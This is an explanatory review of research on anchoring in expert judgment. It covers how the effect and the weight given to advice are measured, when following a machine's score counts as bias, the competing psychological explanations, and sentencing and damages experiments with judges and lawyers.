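# Anchoring of expert judgment on numerical scores and initial suggestions

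## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates close to a number or suggestion they encountered beforehand. Psychologists call the number or suggestion an anchor and the resulting shift in judgment the anchoring effect. By the late 1960s, decision researchers were using the idea to explain how people price gambles, according to *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the field by Chapman and Johnson (2000).

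A few years later, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reported the experiment that made the effect famous. Participants watched the spin of a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100, which looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then took that number as a percentage, said whether African countries made up more or less than that share of the United Nations' members, and afterward estimated the share themselves. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

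Most later experiments also ask participants to compare the quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. The comparison makes sure that people attend to the anchor, but it isn't necessary. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which participants did arithmetic on large numbers and later estimated how common cancer was. Five pages of arithmetic raised the estimates, but one page did not. A number can therefore work as an anchor even when no one asks about it, provided people have given it enough attention.

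The basic result is easy to reproduce. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, dropped the wheel and asked some respondents whether there were more or fewer than 65 African countries in the United Nations, and others whether there were more or fewer than 12. Their average estimates were 48.2 and 26.4, respectively. Without the wheel, however, a respondent might reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the question picked 65 for a reason.

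### Kinds of anchor

An irrelevant anchor carries no information about the thing being judged. The number on the wheel is one example. Chapman and Johnson cite another, in which other researchers showed participants a figure based on their own phone numbers before asking about the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. Chapman and Johnson prefer such anchors for research because any influence they have is clearly a bias. Irrelevant anchors also rule out the explanation that participants treat the number as a hint from the experimenter.

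Despite the fame of the wheel experiment, the evidence is mixed on how strongly people respond to numbers they know to be random. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020) found that a transparently random anchor had no effect on the values people put on a good. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a pooled analysis of the literature, likewise found smaller or null effects for random numbers. But Chapman and Johnson report two of their own experiments in which even participants who called the random anchor uninformative moved toward it.

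Professionals at work usually see informative anchors, which carry some evidence, rather than random numbers. For example, a prosecutor who demands 34 months in prison has read the file, and software that gives an aircraft a threat score (a rating of how dangerous it is) has processed radar data. Such an anchor should influence the person who sees it, but it is hard to say by how much.

People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

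Tversky and Kahneman thought something similar happens when experts state ranges of uncertainty. Someone who must name a value that the Dow Jones index will almost certainly not exceed starts from a best guess and moves upward, usually not far enough. In most of the studies they reviewed, the true value fell outside people's 98 percent ranges about 30 percent of the time, rather than 2 percent. They attributed part of this error to anchoring. In their own test, one group named values at odds of 9 to 1 for 24 quantities. A second group was given those values and put the odds at only 3 to 1.

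All these anchors are numerical. An anchor can also be a categorical label, such as "hostile" or "malignant", but there is little evidence on anchors of this kind. In one experiment in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, participants said whether the average Czech weighs more or less than "a very heavy person" or "a very light person", and then estimated the weight in kilograms. The median estimate was 65 in both groups. With 56 people in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about an officer who reads "hostile" on a screen and must decide whether an aircraft is hostile, because that label is a possible answer to the officer's question, while "a very heavy person" is not an estimate in kilograms.

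### The anchoring index and the weight of advice

A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups means little until one knows how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a standard procedure. A calibration group first answers the questions with no anchor. The experimenters then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so that both are figures some people would have given unprompted. New participants see one anchor or the other, and the experimenters compute the anchoring index:

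Anchoring index = (median answer under high anchor − median answer under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

An invented example will serve for the rest of this section. Two groups of air-defense officers look at the same aircraft on the same display and rate the danger from 0 to 100. One group sees a machine's threat score of 30 and answers 42 on average. The other sees a score of 70 and answers 58. The answers are 16 points apart and the scores 40 points apart, so the index is 0.4. (Averages stand in for medians here, as they often do in practice.)

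The anchoring index varies a good deal from question to question. *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment in which 549 people predicted future events, found a mean index of 0.61 and reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman's mean was 0.49. *Twin-2K-500* also asked about the height of the tallest redwood, with anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet, and its averages work out to an index of about 0.74. The index also depends on the choice of anchors. Chapman and Johnson found that absurdly high anchors still moved people's estimates, but by a smaller fraction of the distance, so an experimenter can lower the index by picking more extreme anchors.

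The index compares two anchored groups, so it cannot show how much each anchor contributed to the difference. A one-sided version compares each anchored group with people who saw no anchor. If officers who saw no score would answer 50, then the high and low scores each moved their group 8 points out of a possible 20. This measure is meaningful only with a real comparison group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no such group and used an official estimate of the disease rate instead, which mixes the anchor's effect with any error people would have made without it.

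Research on advice uses a close relative of the index. In what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a person (the "judge", who need not be a legal one) makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, gives the usual measure, with a reference to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

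Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An officer who first says 50, sees a score of 70 and settles on 58 has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the score, which is a weight of advice of 0.4. Unlike the anchoring index, which requires two groups, weight of advice can be calculated for a single person and can vary from case to case. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* used a ratio of the same form to score individuals for anchoring, with anchors from 0.2 to 1.8 times each person's first answer.

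Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe some awkward properties of the ratio in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, negative when someone moves away from the advice, and greater than 1 when someone overshoots it. Researchers often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1 or discard them, and either can distort the average. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* discarded 12.57 percent of its observations this way.

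The person has just committed to a first estimate, which can itself act as an anchor, so a low weight of advice might reflect strong anchoring on that estimate. Treffenstädt mentions this explanation for why people discount advice, but he reports that studies able to compare explanations favored others, such as people's better access to the reasons behind their own opinions.

Neither formula works for a label such as "hostile", because a person can't move partway to it. Researchers instead count how often people switch from their first answer to the machine's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

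Many experiments instead report an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers within a group. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an overall g of 0.825 for anchoring, so the groups' averages typically differ by about four-fifths of a standard deviation.

### When movement toward an anchor is an error

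None of these measures shows that anyone made a mistake. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. The buyer's estimate will rightly depend on the neighbor's price. To call the officers' 0.4 a bias, we need to know how far a rational person would have moved.

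Suppose that an officer's own estimate is right on average but has some error, and that the machine's score is also right on average, with an error of its own that is unrelated to the officer's. Statisticians measure the size of each error by its variance, the average of the squared error. If both errors follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence) gives the best final estimate:

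Final estimate = initial estimate + w × (score − initial estimate)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

The prior variance is the variance of the officer's own estimate, and the signal variance is that of the machine's score. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same formula for how much weight a judge should give an advisor's estimate. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the advice should get a weight of 75 percent. If the two are equally accurate, it should get 50 percent.

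Solving the first equation for w gives back the weight-of-advice formula. The weight that people actually put on a score and the weight that the score deserves are therefore on the same scale, and the test for bias is a comparison of the two. People are biased toward an anchor when they move further than its accuracy warrants. If the officers' own ratings have a standard deviation of error of 10 points (a variance of 100), the same observed weight of 0.4 can mean quite different things:

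| Standard deviation of the score's error | Warranted weight | What an observed weight of 0.4 means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.80 | Officers use the score half as much as they should |
| 12.2 points | 0.40 | Officers use the score correctly |
| 20 points | 0.20 | Officers move twice as far as they should |
| None: the score is a random number | 0 | All of the movement is bias |

People can give advice too much or too little weight. Treffenstädt describes the discounting of advice as one of the most robust findings in judge-advisor research. Bednarik and Schultze show how much accuracy it loses. If an advisor is three times as accurate as the judge, but the judge believes they are equally accurate, the judge will weight the advice at 50 percent instead of 75. The variance of the final estimate will then be a third of what it was before the advice, whereas the best weighting would have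 cut it to a quarter. This loss is fairly small, and the judge is still much better off than without the advice.

The test is harder to apply to real experiments, mainly because participants can only act on what they know about the machine. Collins makes this objection to a study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure. In the main task of their second experiment, the model's accuracy was around 60 percent. On the cases the model got wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who did not, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring a model they had good reason to trust, and that the same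 workers did better on the cases the model got right. Collins seems to be correct, because people who use an imperfect machine can be expected to do worse on the cases it gets wrong. Such a loss is evidence of bias only when they had grounds to trust the machine less than they did.

The simple formula also fails when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. An officer and a program that both read the same radar return tend to make the same mistakes, so the score adds less than its accuracy alone suggests. In the example, with score errors of 12.2 points, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors lowers the warranted weight from 0.4 to about 0.3. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, people who treat overlapping information as independent make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than with no signal. According to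 work by Agarwal and colleagues, discussed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), radiologists do neglect this overlap, although they also give the AI too little weight overall.

An officer might follow the machine in the right share of cases but choose the wrong cases, and an average weight can hide this error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures it separately by comparing a real decision-maker with a rational one who must rely on the machine equally often but picks the best cases for it. The real person's loss against that benchmark comes from failing to tell the machine's good recommendations from its bad ones. The remaining loss comes from relying on the machine too much or too little.

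### Automation bias

Automation bias differs from anchoring, though writers on AI often treat them as one problem. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, and it can occur without any number. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person adopts a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. An officer who accepts a wrong "friendly" label against the radar evidence makes an error of commission, with no number involved. If the officer instead overlooks an approaching aircraft because no alert sounded, that is an error of omission, and there is no anchor for a judgment to move toward.

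Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person's correct first answer gives way to a machine's wrong one. They usually measure anchoring by how far estimates move, whether or not the anchor was right or came from a machine. Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias. Both occur when a faulty score pulls an officer's rating away from what the radar plainly shows. Anchoring occurs without automation bias when the score is accurate but the officer gives it more weight than it deserves. The rating then moves too far, even though nothing on the display contradicted the machine.

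## Explanations of anchoring and what each predicts for experts

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their explanations lead to different predictions about whether expertise should protect against it. The four main explanations are insufficient adjustment, selective accessibility, scale distortion and conversational inference.

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich later turned this idea into a procedure, which *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step. A person first tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, the person moves some distance away, tests again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an air-defense officer would accept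 any threat score from 40 to 60 for an aircraft that a machine has scored at 90. The officer works down from 90 and stops at 60, although the middle of the range is 50.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed selective accessibility in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. They argued that people who compare something with an anchor consider whether the anchor could be the right value, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are still easy to recall when people make their own estimate. An officer who has considered whether the danger could be 90 will have thought more about the aircraft's speed and its course toward the ship than about the commercial air route it is following.

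According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people interpret the numbers on a scale, but not what they believe about the object. People who have just estimated the weight of a raccoon give lower estimates for a giraffe, because large numbers seem larger after a small one. Similarly, 50 seems low next to a score of 90, so an officer who thinks the aircraft is moderately dangerous picks a higher number to express the same opinion.

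Conversational inference is the simplest explanation. People assume that whoever mentioned a number had a reason to, and they treat it as a hint.

The accounts lead to different expectations about experts, implausible anchors and anchors that people know to be random:

| Account | Expert | Implausible anchor | Anchor known to be random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Anchors less, because fewer values seem plausible | Has no more effect than an anchor just outside the plausible range | Works like any other starting point |
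| Selective accessibility | May anchor as much as a novice | Adds little, because few facts fit it | Works if the person makes the comparison |
| Scale distortion | Anchors less only if the scale itself is familiar | Can distort the scale more than a moderate anchor | Works, because only the size of the number matters |
| Conversational inference | Anchors less, having less need of a hint | Has little effect, because an informed source would not suggest it | Has no effect |

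Some of these entries are debatable because the theories are loosely stated. Selective accessibility's prediction for experts is particularly unclear, because experts know more facts that count against a wrong anchor but also more that could seem to support it.

### Does adjustment stop at the edge of the plausible range?

Insufficient adjustment implies that moving an implausible anchor even further away should make no difference, because people stop adjusting once they reach the edge of the range they find plausible. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, found roughly this pattern when they asked 1,030 Israelis how likely a recession was. Each person first compared the likelihood with one of 51 anchors, from 0 to 100 percent. Anchors from 0 to 40 percent all led to average estimates of about 43 percent. Estimates rose most steeply with anchors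 between 40 and 55 percent, and leveled off again above 90. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues favor selective accessibility, which is also compatible with the flat stretches.

Röseler and colleagues tested a different implication. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those who have to answer quickly should end up closer to it. They ran four preregistered studies (studies whose plans the researchers filed before seeing the data) with 898 people in total:

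- In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and about half of them had only two minutes for 30 rivers. High anchors raised estimates by 1,629 km relative to low anchors under time pressure, and by 1,507 km without it. The difference was not statistically significant.
- In the second, 290 people had between 4 and 22 seconds to mark the distance between two cities on a line. More time made no difference. The anchors pushed answers the wrong way, so that high anchors led to lower estimates.
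- In the third, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two counts of the letter "b", sometimes with only one second to answer. Neither the anchor nor the time limit had a detectable effect.
- In the fourth, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's original questions, some of them within seven seconds. Anchoring was strong and about equally so in both groups.

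The pooled correlation between time pressure and anchoring across the studies was 0.02. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the adjustment model is wrong.

I put most weight on the river study and the study that used the original questions, because the other two found no ordinary anchoring that time pressure could have increased.

Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that even those results could be consistent with adjustment, because people in a hurry may adjust faster and stop at the same place. The results therefore count against a slow, one-way movement from the anchor, but not against the idea that people settle for the first plausible value. They still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a theory, and suggest that people may move back and forth before settling.

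Evidence on mental effort is also inconsistent. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments with 657 people and found no sign that distracting or warning people changed how much they anchored. But in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found signs of effort in an eye-tracking experiment with 31 participants. When the anchor was further from the truth, participants adjusted further away from it, took longer, had wider pupils and felt less confident.

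### Does an anchor change what people recall?

*Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring* (Harris and colleagues, 2019) is the main challenge to selective accessibility. In four experiments, Harris and colleagues repeated a test from an earlier study that they considered a signature of the mechanism. None produced the expected evidence, and neither did a fifth experiment that used a different method. FORRT's online catalog of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the original study in its entry, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*.

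In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník tested more directly whether anchors affect what people recall. Participants compared an item with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If selective accessibility is right, someone who has just compared the price of a car with a very high number should be more likely to think of an expensive car. Bahník found no such effect.

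Röseler and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding the theory as falsified. Harris and colleagues warn that some earlier tests have a shaky theoretical basis, and a failed test is weak evidence against the theory if the test does not really follow from it. The theory also has some support from Bahník and Strack (2016). In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, they reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only facts people would have recalled anyway, and they reported experiments on temperatures in New York that fit this prediction.

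Other results that supporters cite are weaker evidence. In *Similarity, Multiple Estimations and the Anchoring Effect*, participants compared one object with an anchor and then estimated several others. The anchor had more influence on objects that resembled the first one, for both aircraft and hotels. But scale distortion is also supposed to occur only between similar objects (from raccoons to giraffes, but not from tricycles to giraffes), so both theories can explain this result. In another experiment, with 97 students, Yu and colleagues found that anchors led to more eye movements and less time spent looking at the relevant material. They interpret this as evidence of selective accessibility, but a quicker search does not show that people were looking for facts that fit the anchor.

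### Does an anchor only change the use of the scale?

If an anchor merely distorts the scale, its effect should disappear once people have thought about other numbers on the same scale. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague, most of them students. A simulated slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that number in meters. They did this for 13 objects, with a new number each time, and then estimated the 13 sizes in the same order. Twelve other questions in meters therefore came between each anchor and the matching estimate.

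The anchors still affected estimates, which were about 234 meters higher with an anchor of 1,000 than with an anchor of 1, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no significant effect, and the preceding estimate had at most a small one. Scale distortion predicts the opposite, that the most recent number should matter most. Bahník notes that the theory could still be right if participants remembered each anchor, or had already formed an estimate when they made the comparison. It may also still explain why one estimate influences the next.

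Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues' second argument against scale distortion is that anchoring can last. In another of their experiments, people who compared the likelihood of a recession with 80 percent gave estimates 16 points higher than those who compared it with 10 percent. When participants answered again nearly nine days later, without an anchor, the gap was still 4.7 points. A momentary change in the use of the scale could not last that long. However, some participants may have remembered their first estimates.

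Their other results support scale distortion more than the researchers suggest. The recession anchors changed people's answers about unemployment when the answers were percentages, but had no significant effect when people chose from phrases such as "somewhat increase". In a separate experiment, anchors for the average household's charitable donations changed how much people said they would give themselves, but both amounts were in shekels. We would expect roughly these results if anchors mainly affected how people use numbers. Alternatively, the verbal questions may have been too coarse to detect a small change in belief.

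### Is the anchor a hint?

Conversational inference does not easily explain anchoring on the numbers from Bahník's slot machine, since no one could reasonably take them as hints. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments that raise a similar problem. The researchers varied the anchor's relevance to a visual estimation task, and relevance made no difference.

But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had less influence when they were less informative about the answer. The pooled analysis in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found smaller or null effects for random numbers. People probably do treat many anchors as hints, which adds to an anchoring effect that can occur even when they don't.

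### Why no account has won

The metastudy concludes that its results fit adjustment and "noise" accounts best. They fit less well with selective accessibility and with the attitudinal perspective, which treats an anchor much like a persuasive message. Distraction increased anchoring, as expected if moving away from an anchor takes effort. More extreme anchors also had larger effects.

Lee and Morewedge propose the noise account in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. They distinguish the bias toward an anchor from the uncertainty of the person's own judgment, and argue that the bias can have a larger effect when a wider range of values seems plausible. People perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones, so the account predicts that anchors will affect judgments of large quantities more. The results of 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults matched this prediction. The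 account predicts when anchoring will be strong but doesn't explain what causes the bias, so it is compatible with adjustment or another mechanism.

The metastudy does not settle the matter, partly because its result on distraction conflicts with the earlier replications. Its result on extreme anchors is also hard to interpret. Adjustment predicts that the effect grows as an anchor moves toward the edge of the plausible range and stops growing beyond it, but where that edge lies depends on the person. Most experiments also record only the final estimate, and several mechanisms can produce the same estimate. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than one mechanism may contribute to anchoring.

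The adjustment and noise accounts both predict that expertise gives some protection against anchoring, provided that it narrows the range of answers experts find plausible. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* supports this prediction. Participants who were given expertise before the estimation task anchored less than novices. The results did not clearly favor one theory, but the paper suggests that they fit adjustment within a plausible range, and scale distortion, better than selective accessibility. But expertise acquired for an experiment is a limited guide to professional expertise. An officer with 20 years of service may still find a wide range of ratings plausible when the radar picture is ambiguous.

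### Why the explanation matters in practice

The officer in the earlier example moves from 50 to 58 after seeing a threat score of 70. How to correct the extra 8 points depends on what caused them.

If the score changed which facts came to mind, the officer now believes something different about the aircraft. In court, a lawyer would likewise recall more incriminating arguments after hearing a high sentencing demand. Going over the case again will not correct the officer's belief, because the officer will recall the same one-sided facts or read ambiguous radar evidence in light of the score. The second review may even make the officer more confident. Deliberately looking for facts that don't fit the score, or asking a colleague who hasn't seen it, would be more useful.

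If the score changed only how the officer used the scale, the officer's assessment of the aircraft may be intact. The officer would describe the aircraft in the same words and might make the same decision about whether to fire. The 8 points could still do harm if someone else acts on the number, for example under a rule that any aircraft rated above 55 counts as a threat. A judge's sentence is a number of months in prison, so an anchor can lengthen it even if the judge's view of the crime is unchanged.

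If the officer stopped adjusting too early, asking for the lowest plausible rating might help. If the officer took the score as a hint, the 8 points may not need correcting, depending on how accurate the machine is.

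## Experiments with judges and prosecutors

Criminal judges have to turn their view of a crime into a number of months, usually after hearing lawyers propose numbers. The law often leaves them a wide range, and they can disagree a great deal even when they read the same file. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of Englich's experiments with German lawyers and of related work, reports that experienced judges' decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison in one shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in one rape case. Both the adjustment account and the noise account predict strong anchoring in such conditions, because so many answers seem plausible.

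Most of the German experiments used those two cases. Englich and her colleagues wrote the files with help from legal experts and supplied the relevant passages of the penal code. Participants typically read the file, came across a number, said whether it was too low or too high, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

### Demands from prosecutors, students and journalists

Englich and Mussweiler (2001) first tested the ordinary situation, in which a prosecutor demands a particular sentence. They used the rape case, and one of their samples was 19 young trial judges with an average of 9.34 months' experience, according to the teaching site InThinking. The judges gave longer sentences after a high demand than after a low one. This is weak evidence of bias, because a judge with nine months' experience has good reason to listen to a prosecutor.

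Englich and Mussweiler therefore ran a version in which a first-year computer science student made the demand. The judges had more than 15 years' experience on average. According to *Anchoring effect*, a later chapter on this research, the student demanded either 34 or 12 months, and the judges' sentences in the two groups differed by almost 8 months, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.35. A computer science student's opinion on a rape sentence deserves very little weight, so most of this difference looks like error.

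Englich, Mussweiler and Strack extended this work in the four studies of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one, a journalist telephoned during a break in the rape trial and asked some judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and others whether it would be higher or lower than three years. Judges who heard the higher figure gave longer sentences, by 32 percent according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. A journalist might conceivably know what sentences are usual, but judges know that a reporter's question should not affect their decision.

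In another experiment, published in 2005, Englich had a spectator shout either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The shouts also influenced sentences. But *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) notes that the effect in this work could disappear when participants were not asked to evaluate the demand. It also cites research suggesting that people may move toward an anchor partly to be consistent with their own answer to the comparison question. For example, someone who has just said that five years is too high may feel committed to a sentence a little below it. Real judges don't have to answer such a question, so experiments that ask it may exaggerate how much an irrelevant number affects sentences in court.

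### Random demands and loaded dice

The other three studies in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* examined numbers that participants knew were random and how anchors affect memory.

In one experiment, practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a case about a woman caught shoplifting from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. They had read in the instructions that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise, but they still gave longer sentences when the demand was nine months.

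Some participants may not have believed the instructions, so the next study had participants produce the demand themselves. They threw a pair of dice, which the experimenters had loaded to total three or nine, and wrote the result on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Afterward, 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gives the average sentences as 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine, which makes the index 0.42. The whole difference is bias, because the number was random.

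The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some early courtroom experience, not established judges. Retellings often get this wrong, and even Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describe them as judges sentencing a robber. The evidence that experienced judges respond to a number they know to be random comes from the study with the written instructions, where it is harder to rule out that participants didn't believe the number was random.

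An experiment by Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, makes it possible to compare the dice with a real prosecutor's demand. They gave a very similar shoplifting file to 163 people, about half of them junior lawyers and the rest students of other subjects. The demands were again three and nine months, but this time participants had no reason to think them random. A defense lawyer always asked for one month. Englich and Soder also had participants write about a happy or a sad event in their lives, to test whether mood affects anchoring:

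| Participants | Average sentence after a demand of 3 months | Average sentence after a demand of 9 months | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, sad mood | 4.85 | 7.44 | 0.43 |
| Junior lawyers, happy mood | 5.42 | 8.60 | 0.53 |
| Students, sad mood | 3.07 | 6.19 | 0.52 |
| Students, happy mood | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.04 |

Legal training gave no visible protection against anchoring in this experiment. The lawyers anchored in either mood, while the happy students did not. The lawyers were also more confident in their sentences (6.36 against 4.82 on a nine-point scale). The result for happy students rests on a few dozen people and a barely significant interaction, so it may not be reliable.

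A prosecutor's demand produced an index of 0.43 to 0.53 among junior lawyers, and the dice produced 0.42. If lawyers weighed numbers by their relevance, the dice should have had much less influence than the prosecutor. The two experiments differed in other ways, though, and Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a later experiment by Glöckner and Englich (2015) in which relevant anchors had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones had none. That result is hard to reconcile with the dice study, which Englich also worked on.

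The last of the four studies tested whether a demand changes what lawyers think of. Incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one, as selective accessibility predicts. The result deserves some caution because tests of that theory by Harris and colleagues and by Bahník failed. Research on civil claims also suggests that a demand can change the award without changing how people judge the harm. In a mock-jury experiment by Chapman and Bornstein, a plaintiff's lawyer either named no amount or asked for $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion. Larger requests led to larger awards, but according to Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, people did not think the plaintiff had suffered more.

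### American judges and civil damages

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich have run similar experiments since about 2000 with American judges attending training conferences. They place each test among several hypothetical cases and usually don't ask the judges for a comparison with the anchor, so their work partly avoids the problem that Imhoff and Nickolaus raise.

In the best-known experiment, federal magistrate judges read about a plaintiff whom a delivery truck had badly injured. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of these judges denied it. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had seen no motion. The lower average was about 31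 percent of the way from the unanchored average to $75,000. To rule on the motion, however, the judges had to decide whether the claim was worth more than $75,000, which is the kind of comparison that many anchoring experiments ask for before an estimate.

Other experiments used numbers that the law told judges to ignore:

- Some judges learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000, and they awarded less than judges who heard no figure. Others learned that the plaintiff would not take less than $10 million, and they awarded more. The materials reminded everyone that the rules of evidence forbid the use of settlement talks.
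- Bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. The Supreme Court had recently held that the original rate was irrelevant, and the materials said so. Judges who learned that it had been 21 percent still set a higher rate than those who did not know it.

These judges broke a legal rule, but their estimates may not have been worse. A plaintiff who would accept $175,000 has revealed something about the strength of the claim, and a loan at 21 percent probably went to a risky borrower. The law may exclude such facts for reasons other than accuracy, such as encouraging people to settle. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that nearly all the anchors in this research could have conveyed some information. Even the frivolous motion could have been a sign that the defendant thought little of the claim. They regard the dice study as the only direct test with an obviously irrelevant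 number, but consider it so odd that participants might not have taken it seriously.

One experiment tried to make the anchor less informative by attributing it to a television program. Administrative law judges read about a secretary whose supervisor had insulted her with racial slurs and then fired her when she complained. She testified that she had seen a similar plaintiff win damages on a "court TV show". Judges given no amount awarded a median of $6,250, while those told the plaintiff had won $415,300 awarded a median of $50,000. The second median was eight times the first, but only 11 percent of the way from it to the anchor. The anchor had some relevance, because an award in a similar case is normally a sensible guide, but a television show is a poor source for one.

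In 2015 Rachlinski and colleagues reported four further experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. A plaintiff's passing mention of a television award again influenced damages. In another experiment, judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on awards. This is hard to justify, because a cap is meant to cut awards that exceed it and gives no reason to raise those below it. Judges who sentenced two defendants also gave different sentences depending on which came first, although the order did not change how serious either crime was. The remaining experiment tested the effect of scale by comparing sentences in months with sentences in years.

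### Whether the defense loses by speaking second

In German trials, the prosecution makes its closing speech before the defense does. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack argued in 2005 that this puts defendants at a disadvantage, because the prosecutor's demand anchors everything that follows. In a review, Englich proposes letting the defense go first.

The argument depends on a primacy effect, meaning that the earlier of two anchors has more influence. An unpublished manuscript that Englich and her colleagues cited had found longer sentences when the prosecution went first. But a recency effect, in which the later anchor has more influence, is just as conceivable, since the judge hears the defense's figure last.

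Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this in a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students. The students read a detailed file on a man who had found his partner kissing someone else in a bar and killed the other man with a blow from a bottle. German law allows anything from one year to 15 for manslaughter, depending on the circumstances. The students then read both closing speeches, with the demands and their order varied, and wrote down a sentence. No one asked them to say whether a demand was too high or too low. The results, in months, were:

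| Prosecution's demand | Defense's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defense first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defense's demand added about 0.37. The order of the demands made practically no difference. Across the three pairs of demands, sentences averaged 92.3 months when the prosecution spoke first and 92.1 when the defense did.

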